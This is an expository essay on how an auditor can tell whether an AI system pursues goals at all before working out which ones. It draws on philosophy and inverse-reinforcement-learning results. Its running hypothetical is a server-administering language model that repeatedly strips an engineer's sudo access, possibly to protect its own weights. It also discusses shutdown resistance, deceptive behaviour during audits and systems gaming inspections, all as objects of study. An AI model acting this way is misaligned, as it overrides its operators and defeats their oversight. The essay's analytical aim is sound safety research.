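# Establishing That a Deployed AI System Is Goal-Directed Before Identifying Its Goals

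## Two questions about one system: does it have goals, and which

Goal-directedness is the property of selecting actions because of the outcomes they lead to. On most accounts, a chess program that gives up a bishop to force mate is goal-directed and a pocket calculator is not. The distinction matters in AI safety because many of the field's worst scenarios begin with a system that pursues the wrong goal. Engineers train a modern neural network by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it performs well, not by writing goals into it. Nobody can simply read off from those weights whether the network pursues anything, so researchers have to infer it, mostly from what the system does.

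The following case illustrates the inference and builds on a brief example in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025). A company lets a language model administer one of its servers. The model can read files, run commands and change user accounts, and the server also holds a copy of the model's own weights. An engineer finds that she has lost sudo access, the right to run any command with full administrative power. The logs show that the model removed it. She restores it, the model removes it again two days later, and the company calls in an auditor.

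The auditor can ask whether the model removed the engineer's access to bring about some outcome and, if so, which one. It may have been protecting its weights from interference. It may have been tightening security, as its written instructions required, by removing rights the engineer didn't need for her job. Or it may have continued a pattern from its training text, which contained many server-hardening scripts that remove sudo rights at about this point, without pursuing any outcome. Under the last explanation, the model is in this respect a device, meaning a system we can describe as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, without mentioning a goal. Under the first two, it is an agent, which here means only that it is goal-directed. Many products sold as "AI agents" might not be agents in this sense.

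### Policies, utility functions and access

A policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that maps a system's inputs to its actions. The notation π(a | s) is the probability that the system takes action a in situation s. A utility function represents a goal by scoring outcomes. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, it is called a reward function.

The Markov decision process is the usual way to connect the two. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a taken in state s leads to state s′, a utility U(s) for each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later outcomes count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is optimal for U if it maximises the expected value of U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + … over the states that follow. On the server, a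 state covers the accounts, files and running programs, an action is a command, and the transition probabilities describe what each command does. A utility function that assigns 1 to every state in which nobody can alter the weights, and 0 to all others, represents the goal of protecting the weights. A real language model has access to only part of the state, the text it is given, which complicates the mathematics but doesn't change the two questions. The auditor can observe the policy in action but has to infer the utility function, if there is one.

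How well she can do this depends on her access to the system. With black-box access, she chooses inputs and sees outputs. With white-box access, she can also read and alter the weights and activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output). In some audits, she gets only a log of what the system did last week.

### The weaker claim and the stronger one

If a model's goal is to protect its weights, it has some goal, but a model can have a goal without having that one. The probability that the model has some goal is therefore at least as high as the probability that it has any particular goal, and can be much higher. Suppose an auditor lists nineteen candidate goals, assumes that the model has at most one of them, and gives each a probability of 5%, which leaves 5% for no goal at all. She is then 95% sure that the model has a goal but only 5% sure of any particular one.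 If she rules out weight protection, the other eighteen goals account for 90 of the remaining 95 percentage points, so her confidence that the model has a goal falls only from 95% to about 94.7%. Similarly, a neighbour who sees a torch moving from room to room in an empty house is sure that somebody is looking for something, even though she doesn't yet know what it is.

Proving that the system has a particular goal would answer both questions. It is harder to prove that the system has no goals, because that requires ruling out every candidate, including those nobody has thought of.

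Candidate goals can also overlap. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss the stock example of a mouse that runs towards cheese in a maze. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it now and eat it later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. More generally, they ask how anyone could tell a goal described by n propositions from one described by the same n propositions and one more. When goals overlap, the auditor can no longer add up their probabilities as in the example above, but the inequality still holds. The overlap is also an argument for asking the weaker question, since the mouse has a goal on every one of these readings.

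### Which goals count

The 95% came from a list of goals, and it depends on which goals the list includes. If the auditor adds "issue exactly the commands that this policy issues", the model meets that goal perfectly. So would a stone or a random number generator with a matching entry, which makes "it has some goal" certain but uninformative. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wanted to count "human well-being" as a goal but not "pick actions that start with the letter A", though he said he did not know how to draw the line in theory.

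Goals the system cannot affect cause a similar failure. In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's variations, the maze contains no cheese. No route leads to cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting it as a cheese-seeker could.

A list of candidate goals that is too short causes the opposite error, because a system whose goal the auditor didn't imagine will look like a device. So even a test that detects a goal without identifying it depends on an assumption about what the goal could be.

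### Three meanings of "goal-directed"

Researchers also mean different things by the word. Its predictive sense goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) described three strategies for predicting what an object will do. The physical stance uses the object's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the object works as designed, so anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent. The observer works out what the object ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. If this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, Dennett considers the system a believer in the fullest sense.

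Dennett saw that the predictive sense of having a goal could include everything. The lectern in his lecture hall could be described as a perfectly rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and this description correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew what it would do, and the talk of belief and desire added no predictive power. In the predictive sense, therefore, a system has a goal only if attributing that goal to it predicts its behaviour better than some other description does.

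Dennett held that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether the stance succeeds is an objective matter. An engineer can predict a thermostat without saying it wants anything, and a Martian with unlimited powers of calculation could predict people the same way. Dennett argued that the Martian could foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and still not notice that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

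On this view, a system can have goals without there being any fact, even a hidden one, about which goals it has. Dennett allowed that two rival readings of someone may be about equally good, and both better than any other, in which case there is no fact about which is right. He thought this possibility negligible in practice for human beings, and borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had noted that the longer an enciphered text is, the smaller the chance that two unrelated decipherings both fit. A week of server logs is comparable to a short text, so an auditor who has only that much evidence will find the possibility harder to dismiss.

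In its responsive sense, "goal-directed" means that a system's behaviour would change if the consequences of that behaviour changed. Shah illustrates this with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches ahead for the best move, while the other looks up its move in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program keeps making the moves that suited the old rules, and loses. Causal definitions of agency turn this idea into a formal test. They must also specify whether the system can learn about the change before its response is judged, which the example leaves implicit.

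In the internal sense, a system is goal-directed if its mechanism represents possible outcomes and selects actions by how it evaluates them. Shah resisted making search the criterion, because a program that searches its options for one beginning with "A" has no meaningful goal, and many people pursue goals that are not stored in the brain as items they consult to choose actions. Dennett separated the empirical claim that people's behaviour shows the pattern of belief and desire, which he thought beyond doubt, from the empirical claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces it, for which he found the evidence respectable but far from overwhelming. Rajcic and Søgaard add the case of a mouse that is on its way to the cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow, so nothing in its head represents cheese. An auditor who examined that mouse's internal states might correctly conclude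 that it has a goal but misidentify the goal.

### A stone, a thermostat, a lookup table and AlphaGo

The three senses agree about a stone and about very little else.

| System | Predictive: does a goal predict it better than the alternatives? | Responsive: would it act differently if the consequences changed? | Internal: does it represent outcomes and select by them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | No | No |
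| Thermostat | Barely | No, unless its maker counts as part of it | Only in a very thin sense |
| Giant lookup table | Yes | As far as its entries reach | No |
| AlphaGo's policy network alone | Yes | No, short of retraining | Open |
| AlphaGo with tree search | Yes | In part | Yes |

"The stone wants to reach the ground" correctly predicts that the stone will fall, but the law of gravity also predicts when it will land, so the goal adds nothing. The stone would fall the same way if someone lit a furnace where it was going to land. Rajcic and Søgaard consider a stone that cannot move at all, and put it in the maze in place of the mouse. Because this stone has no alternatives, it does as well as it can at getting cheese, and a careless test that compared its behaviour with the best available to it would wrongly classify it as having that goal.

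Dennett counted the thermostat as an intentional system, though about the most degenerate one that could hold anyone's attention. It turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all and only those cases, so the goal gives a common explanation for behavior that physiology would explain case by case. A thermostat looks like a poor candidate under that condition, since one mechanism, a switch that closes below a set temperature, accounts for everything it does.

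A thermostat compensates when someone opens a window, which looks like pursuit of a goal. But an open window changes only the temperature, not what the switch does. If an electrician rewires the system so that the switch turns on a cooler, the thermostat will keep closing the switch as the room gets colder. The manufacturer would have built the thermostat the other way round if switches had worked like that, so whether the system has a goal depends on whether the manufacturer counts as part of it. The specific goal of keeping the room warm comes from the thermostat's wiring to the room. Dennett pointed out that the same mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

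The philosopher Ned Block introduced the lookup table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a paper about intelligence. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour. Block imagines a very large team picking out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always answers sensibly, and storing them all in a machine. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on. The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour, but Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its answers is that of the programmers, who worked them all out in advance.

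Block's table can be adapted to goals by filling it with the moves that a single-minded negotiator would make in every possible conversation within the hour. The table is then exactly as goal-directed as the negotiator in the predictive sense, since no conversation of that length could tell them apart. It is not goal-directed at all in the internal sense. In the responsive sense, the answer depends on which entries a table has. Shah's noughts-and-crosses table fails as soon as the rules change because it has no entries for the new game. Block's table has an entry for every possible conversation within the hour, so it responds correctly to any change that shows up in what the other party types, but not to other changes.

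Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the inner processing that produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner workings. For an auditor, that dispute matters less than the physical impossibility of building the conversational table. Noughts and crosses, however, has only a few thousand positions, so a perfect player of that game can be a list.

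AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a better model of modern systems because it has separable parts. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe them in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A policy network proposes moves by assigning a probability to each legal move on the board, and a value network evaluates positions. A tree search uses both networks to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. Silver and colleagues report that the networks played at the level of the best search programs of the time without any lookahead.

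Assuming that the policy network is trying to win predicts its moves well, even when it runs without search. Now suppose the rule changes so that the lower score wins. The network alone keeps playing by the old rule until somebody retrains it. The full program, though a textbook planner, adapts only partly. Where its search plays a line out to the end and counts the score, the result reverses, but the value network still supplies estimates based on the old rule. The full program is clearly goal-directed in the internal sense, since it examines future positions and uses them to choose its moves. Nobody programmed a search into the policy network, and only work on its internals can show whether training can produce planning there. The same is true of a language model, although the software around it may supply a search or planning loop that the network lacks.

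### Behaviour or structure: Shimi and Ngo

Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, argued in an online post of June 2020 that goal-directedness should be defined only by a system's behaviour. People want to know whether less goal-directed systems are safer, and whether they can compete with more goal-directed ones. Shimi reasoned that safety and competitiveness depend only on what a system does, so goal-directedness should too. On his view, two systems that behave alike in every possible environment are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a lookup table and the other a little man. He allowed that source code and weights could help researchers work out a system's complete behaviour, and therefore how goal-directed it is.

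Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that anger also helps predict whether a person is safe to be near, yet two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, and a purely behavioural definition of anger would miss that people can fake it. He also doubted the thought experiment. Apart from infinite lookup tables, he saw no way to build two generally intelligent systems with the same behaviour but fundamentally different cognition, and he did not want such a remote possibility to shape an everyday concept. He gave AlphaGo as a practical example. It would be difficult to tell the value network alone from the full program with search by their play, but knowing which one you face is very useful for predicting moves in new positions.

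Shimi conceded that his argument from safety and competitiveness probably failed, but kept the intuition that identical behaviour means identical goal-directedness. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he later called the original post confused and credited Ngo's comments. He also stressed that checking a system for goal-directedness probably requires knowledge of its structure, since there is no other tractable way to find out what it will do. A commenter there pointed out that a deceptive goal-directed system could put on any behaviour for a while. Shimi replied that it must eventually behave goal-directedly to achieve anything. That is fair as a point about definitions, but it doesn't help an auditor much, because the audit may end before the system behaves that way.

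Shimi's definition requires a system's complete behaviour over all environments, which no auditor has. An auditor must extrapolate from a finite record, and for that purpose Ngo's point about AlphaGo seems right whichever definition one accepts.

Between the two posts, Shimi and co-authors reviewed the literature and drew from it five tests for a definition of goal-directedness. The definition must not count every utility function as a goal. As a system becomes more goal-directed, an explanation by goals should predict its behaviour increasingly better than a mechanical one, the system should adapt better to changed surroundings, and its goals should reach further ahead. Shimi and co-authors found this last idea mostly among writers on AI alignment. The system should also pursue its goal more efficiently, but it needs only a minimal ability to reach it, since a bad chess player can still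 be trying to win. Many of these tests can't be applied without a candidate goal; efficiency, for example, can only be measured relative to one. Only adaptation looks measurable without a named goal, and even there somebody has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting and which as breaking down.

### Which answer to look for first

Identifying a goal can take up much of an auditor's limited time. If the model on the server is continuing a pattern from old scripts, that time is wasted, and the auditor should instead find out which inputs trigger the pattern. The remedy also depends on whether the model has a goal. A rule that stops it from editing the permission file is enough if it is only continuing a pattern, but a model that has the goal of locking the engineer out may change the engineer's password instead.

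Some risks can also be anticipated without knowing which goals a system has. Shah quotes the saying "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to make the point that a system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to collect power and resources. If that reasoning holds, an auditor who knows only that the model pursues some long-term goal has grounds to test whether it resists shutdown. Knowing only that the model has a goal is not enough for this argument, because the goal might be short-term.

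There are good reasons to test for a specific goal before establishing that a system has goals at all. One reader of Shimi's first post pointed out that a system can be dangerous without goals if it makes large irreversible changes too fast for anyone to stop, and a mindless script that locks out every administrator does as much damage as a scheming one. For a product built to complete tasks, the finding that it pursues some goal may be neither surprising nor alarming, and the important question is which goal. The specific test is also sometimes easy to run. The auditor could move the weights to another machine and see whether the model still removes the engineer's access. If it stops doing so on the old machine and starts on the new one, she has learned something about both questions without having to settle the general one first.

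Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and they prefer observing systems in realistic simulations to attributing goals to them. They interpret Dennett's approach as giving up on objective measurement, though Dennett tried to discourage that reading when he called the success of the intentional stance an objective fact. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because both accept that a verdict depends on which descriptions are compared, and an auditor can at least state which ones she compared.

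Shah's worry is harder to answer. People tend to describe things they do not understand as pursuing goals, as they once did with wind and rain, and they drop the description once they know how the thing works. An auditor may therefore say that a model wants something largely because she does not know how it works. To rule that out, she has to know how well a description without goals could explain the same logs.

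## Why the same behaviour fits an agent and a system with no goals

A description without goals can always match the server logs exactly as well as the best description with goals. This follows from a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a utility function from behaviour. These methods usually assume that the observed person or machine acts optimally, apart perhaps from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann dropped the assumption and asked what an observer could still infer.

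### Splitting a policy into a planner and a utility function

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a policy π by a pair (p, U), where U is a utility function and p is a planner, a rule that takes a utility function as input and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the system's rationality, irrationality and bias. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(U) = π. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy. She can predict every action in every state, so she would learn nothing from watching further.

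Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every utility function U, some planner satisfies p(U) = π. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever utility function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any utility function. The model that removes the engineer's access could have any goal, even giving her more access, if its planner is flawed in a way that produces this behaviour.

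### Three explanations of a two-state policy

For example, a very small version of the server has two states, ON, in which the engineer has sudo access, and OFF, in which she doesn't. The model can either "switch", which reverses her access, or "leave", which keeps it as it is. Its policy is to switch in ON and leave in OFF, so she loses her access and doesn't get it back.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs, which anyone can build mechanically from any policy. For a given policy, they assign a utility to each action in each state.

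| Pair | Switch in ON | Leave in ON | Switch in OFF | Leave in OFF | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Returns the policy whatever the utilities are |
| Greedy planner, utility for doing what the model did | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate utility |
| Anti-greedy planner, opposite utility | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate utility |

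In ON, the greedy planner compares 1 for switching with 0 for leaving, and switches. The anti-greedy planner compares −1 with 0, chooses the lower number, and switches too. The indifferent planner switches without using the numbers. All three leave the access alone in OFF, so no one could use logs to tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about humans, so they assumed that a person has a utility function and worried about finding the right one. For an auditor, the three pairs raise an earlier problem, because they also differ on whether there is an agent. The indifferent pair describes a device, the greedy pair describes a perfect agent, and the anti-greedy pair describes an agent that always does the worst thing by its own standards.

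The pairs also show that the auditor can't tell whether the system is an agent without knowing how its planner would respond to other utility functions, because the observed policy is its response to only one. If someone replaced the zeros with a utility function based on human welfare, an indifferent planner would return the same policy, whereas the greedy planner would return a different one.

The greedy pair attributes to the model the trivial goal of issuing exactly the commands it issues. The behaviour gives an auditor no rule for excluding that goal.

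Even a sensible explanation of a policy has a counterpart with the signs reversed. If a planner p and a utility function U are compatible with the policy, so are −U and a planner that negates any utility function it is given before applying p. Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural example of opposite goals leading to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, given the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he has the tens. An investigator who knew what the variables in her mental algorithm stood for could tell which goal she had.

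### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description. They argue that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be, and that the pair a sensible person would endorse is much more complicated.

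The proof for the degenerate pairs starts with the simplest pair compatible with the policy. Running that pair's planner on its utility function outputs the policy. The no-goal pair wraps this policy in a planner that ignores its input, and attaches a utility function that is zero everywhere. This takes only a few more lines of code, so the no-goal pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. The greedy pair needs a utility function that runs the policy and gives 1 for a match, plus a short loop that picks the highest-scoring action. The anti-greedy pair needs the same code with two more minus signs. If c is the most code that any of the three pairs adds, all three are within c of the minimum. Adding minus signs to a sensible pair also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite either.

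Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complicated. They call their arguments mostly qualitative, since a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem. One argument is that a sensible account of a person must specify how irrational she is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to say how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and that some change their minds when they hear an argument. A particular verdict on someone's rationality therefore adds information that her policy doesn't contain. Finally, people have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to goals and haven't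 found one.

These arguments make it likely that the sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture also requires a simpler program that produces the same policy. A person's policy is enormously complicated, and the shortest program for it might go through her beliefs and goals. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus some extra instructions, making them slightly longer. This seems quite likely for a chess engine. The shortest description of its moves in every possible position is presumably its search and its scoring rule, so an indifferent planner for the engine would consist of a search for checkmate plus an instruction to ignore the official utility function. Since that planner would still search for checkmate, calling it a device would do little more than relabel it. The conjecture is more plausible for people, whose behaviour is messier, and perhaps for language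 models trained to predict what people write.

Even where the sensible pair is the simplest, its description is shorter than the alternative's only by the length of the wrapping. How much that matters depends on how the auditor converts length into probability. The standard rule halves a description's prior probability for each extra bit, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less probable. Two pairs of "comparable complexity" can therefore have very different probabilities.

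The number of bits depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Their proof holds only for languages in which operations such as taking a maximum or ignoring an input take little code, and it is still an open problem which languages count as reasonable. Switching from one language to another changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. In the two-state example, the whole policy can be specified with one bit per state, so the choice of language would determine which description is shortest.

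Other measures of simplicity run into the same difficulty. Penalising running time may not exclude the greedy pair. That pair runs the policy once for every action it considers, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a planner could recognise this kind of utility function and skip the repetition. Limiting only the utility function's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose utility function is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a new pair that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest. An auditor can still penalise complexity when she weighs explanations by probability, but she has to choose and defend the language in which she measures it.

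### Rationality as a premise: Davidson and Lewis

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked how anyone can interpret another person from scratch. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would have moved in other circumstances. She must work out from these facts what he believes, desires and means.

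Lewis proposes six principles to guide an interpreter, two of which matter here. Under the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires she ascribes to Karl, the person she is interpreting, must give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his action should have the highest expected utility of those open to him. Under the Principle of Charity, she should ascribe to him the beliefs and values that we would have in his place, allowing for his evidence and upbringing. Lewis takes this idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who looked for a theory that finds the other person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

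In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the Rationalization Principle fixes the planner in advance. An interpreter who has assumed that Karl maximises expected utility can't then claim to have discovered it.

Lewis allowed that Karl might have no beliefs or desires at all, and held that the principles only constrain what these are like if he has them. He thought almost every human being has a set of beliefs and desires that fits the principles, and considered this an empirical claim, though one so well confirmed that we take it for granted. But the Rationalization Principle alone cannot rule anyone out, because the interpreter can always ascribe to Karl a desire to move his arm exactly as he moved it. This is another case of the greedy pair, and the Principle of Charity has to exclude it by requiring Karl's basic values to resemble ours.

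People can interpret each other fairly well by the principle of charity, which here means assuming that others want what we would want in their place. It is much harder to say what we would want if we were a language model administering a server. If an auditor assumes that the model values what she values, she is guessing its goal before establishing that it has one.

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examine the mathematics behind this approach. Davidson and Lewis both relied on a representation theorem: if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can derive probabilities and utilities that represent her beliefs and desires. Following two earlier critics, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that such a theorem establishes only that we can represent the person this way. To conclude that she really has those beliefs and desires, we must also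 assume that having them consists in being representable this way. They also argue that existing decision theories leave the interpreter with several answers, don't apply to ordinary people, or need information the interpreter can't get.

Lewis did not think that two complete interpretations could both fit perfectly and still differ about what Karl wants. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints", and he would presumably have said the same about the degenerate pairs. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he nevertheless considered what to say if several interpretations tied for best, and one of his suggestions was to accept only what they agree on. If every tied interpretation gave the model some goal, an auditor could then report that it has one without knowing which. She cannot do this with the degenerate pairs,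 because one of them gives the model no goal.

The postscript also corrects the original problem by interpreting Karl as a member of a kind. Lewis compares him to a defective pocket calculator, whose internal states we interpret by how they function in calculators of that model, even though they function differently in the broken one. With a language model, the relevant kind might be all copies with the same weights, models trained by the same method, or language models in general. Lewis admitted that when different choices of kind favour different interpretations, what the individual wants is to that extent indeterminate.

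### Allowing only goals about outcomes

The definition of goal-directedness given at the start concerns outcomes, so one obvious reply is to exclude utilities that score the actions themselves. For the small server, only two utilities then remain, U(ON) and U(OFF).

Suppose for now that the model acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the standard test, due to Ng and Russell, for whether a policy π is optimal for a utility function U on states. For every action a,

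(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹U ≥ 0.

U lists the utility of each state, P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹U gives the long-run value of following the policy from each state. The inequality therefore means that the system never gains by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

On the server, the value of OFF under the model's policy is U(OFF)/(1 − γ), and the value of ON is U(ON) + γU(OFF)/(1 − γ). The model switches the access off in ON and leaves it alone in OFF, so the value of OFF must be at least that of ON, which simplifies to U(OFF) ≥ U(ON). We can therefore infer from the behaviour that if the model prefers either state, it prefers OFF, where the engineer is locked out.

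Only two of the four possible policies fit a preference for one state over the other. A model that always switches would have to value OFF at least as much as ON when it is in ON, and ON at least as much as OFF when it is in OFF. This is possible only if it values both states equally, which means it has no preference between them. The same holds for a model that always leaves the access alone.

This is an improvement, but it assumes that the planner is optimal. If the planner is unknown, the indifferent pair still fits the behaviour, because its utility function is zero for outcomes as well. A model whose goal is for the engineer to have access, but which always picks the worst means to that end, also fits.

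The restriction also depends on what a state includes. Armstrong and Mindermann note in a footnote that their framework can handle behaviour that depends on the past by encoding the whole history in the state. A real server does something similar when it logs every command. A log whose last line is "switch" is then an outcome, and a utility function that rewards it makes constant switching optimal. The auditor could rule that log entries don't count as outcomes, but a system trained to pass inspections might have a goal that concerns little except the log's contents, and her rule would exclude that goal by definition.

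### Watching the system in many environments

Another reply is to collect more varied evidence. Amin and Singh imagine a psychologist who can repeatedly rebuild a mouse's maze. In one maze, the mouse always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get something from a square y on the way. She moves the walls and finds that the mouse chooses y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. She now knows that y matters to the mouse and has some idea of how much.

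An experimenter who can make any action lead to any state can do much better. She first offers the agent direct choices between pairs of states, such as ON and OFF, and runs a knockout tournament to find the best state and the worst. For every other state, she then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches its choice. Amin and Singh prove that this recovers the utility function to any desired accuracy, except for its zero point and its units, which never affect behaviour. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because she can test many states at once.

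They concede that real experimenters don't have this much control, but more modest experiments can reveal what a single maze can't. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, with true utilities between 0 and 10, the error on the worst square still averaged more than 5 with the best single-maze method they found. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes a related point about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person acts alongside a machine and helps it learn what she wants. The ambiguity remains as long as the two share only one environment.

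All this assumes that there is a goal to identify. Amin and Singh point out that a constant utility function makes every policy optimal, so it fits the results of any number of experiments. They therefore require their method to succeed only when the true utility function isn't constant. When it is constant, the method may output anything, and they remark that researchers are usually studying an agent they already believe to have preferences. An auditor who ran the full procedure on a device would still get a utility function.

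A constant utility function is still often a poor explanation. A system that chose between two options by tossing a coin would match a given utility function twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. However, a system with no goals need not choose at random, and a lookup table copied from an agent's choices would match every time.

More environments also help much less if the system may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of ambiguity can persist however many tasks the observer sets. All the environments can be treated as one large environment whose state records which of them the system is in. The system's behaviour across all of them is then a single policy, so their first theorem still applies. Suppose the auditor moves the model's weights to another machine and the model keeps removing the engineer's access on the old one. The auditor can conclude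 that the model wasn't protecting its weights if it is competent and knows about the move, but not if it may reason badly.

### Adding assumptions about what is reasonable

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about which utility functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone. People evidently share many of them, because they often agree about what others want and how rationally they pursue it.

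One common assumption is noisy rationality, which means the system takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. It therefore usually takes the best action and seldom makes a serious mistake. This assumption fixes the planner, so an observer can infer a lot about the utility function from behaviour. But it treats mistakes as random, so an observer who relies on it will interpret a repeated error as a preference.

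With such assumptions, the auditor can also prejudge whether the system is an agent. If she excludes the indifferent planner, she has already decided that it is one. She needs assumptions that allow both kinds of description and specify how well each must fit the behaviour. She also has fewer assumptions to rely on than someone interpreting a colleague, because the assumptions people share are about people, and it's unclear how many of them hold for a language model.

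### What the list of candidate goals decides

Suppose the auditor assumes optimality, ignores constant utility functions, and calls a policy goal-directed if it is optimal for some utility function on her list. The small server has four possible policies, and the number that count as goal-directed depends on which utility functions are on the list.

| Candidate goals on the list | Policies that pass, out of four |
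|---|---|
| Any utilities for actions and states | 4 |
| Any utilities for ON and OFF | 2 |
| Any utilities for states that also record the last command | 4 |
| Only "the engineer has no access" | 1 |

With the first list, the auditor can conclude that the system has a goal before she opens the logs. If the system passed with the last list, which contains only one goal, she would learn both that it has a goal and what that goal is. A failure would show only that the system isn't optimally pursuing that goal.

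Testing against the compromise list, with utilities for ON and OFF, can still misclassify a system. Suppose a program must rotate access between two shifts of engineers, and its goal is for access to change hands every time. Its policy is always to switch, so it fails the test and the auditor classifies it as a device. She can correct this by letting the state record the last command, but then every policy passes again. She could instead add "access changes hands" to the list as another goal, but only if she had already thought of it.

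## Weighing an agent description against a mechanical one

A pass-or-fail test classifies any policy that isn't on its list as a device, even if no simple device would behave that way either. The auditor can do better by describing the system both as an agent and as a device, then comparing how well each description predicts what it did. Psychologists had already worked out how to infer a goal from behaviour, which is one half of this comparison.

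Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people recognise each other's goals by running a planner backwards. The observer works out how somebody with each possible goal would act, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The first factor on the right assumes noisy rationality, and the second is the observer's prior for each goal. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked targets, pausing each animation partway to ask where the dot was heading. People rated two targets about equally likely while the dot's path was close to the shortest route to both, and became confident once it took a step that suited only one. The model that best predicted these ratings allowed the dot to change its goal along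 the way. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, such models can also closely match how people infer beliefs, costs and habits.

Both the participants' task and the model assumed that the dot had a goal. The experimenters told the participants that each dot was an intelligent alien on its way to a goal. The model's probabilities for the goals always add up to 1, so it would also assign a goal to a marble rolling through the maze. Baker and colleagues mention inferring whether something is an intentional agent only as a possible extension.

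### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) add the missing alternative, a mechanical description of the system. They record the system's inputs x and outputs y over T steps, then calculate how probable those outputs are if the system is a device and if it is an agent. Each calculation uses a mixture, a weighted average of many models' predictions.

The device mixture is

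M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x),

where each device d goes directly from the history so far to probabilities for the next output, and w_d is its prior weight. The agent mixture is

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u π_u(y | x),

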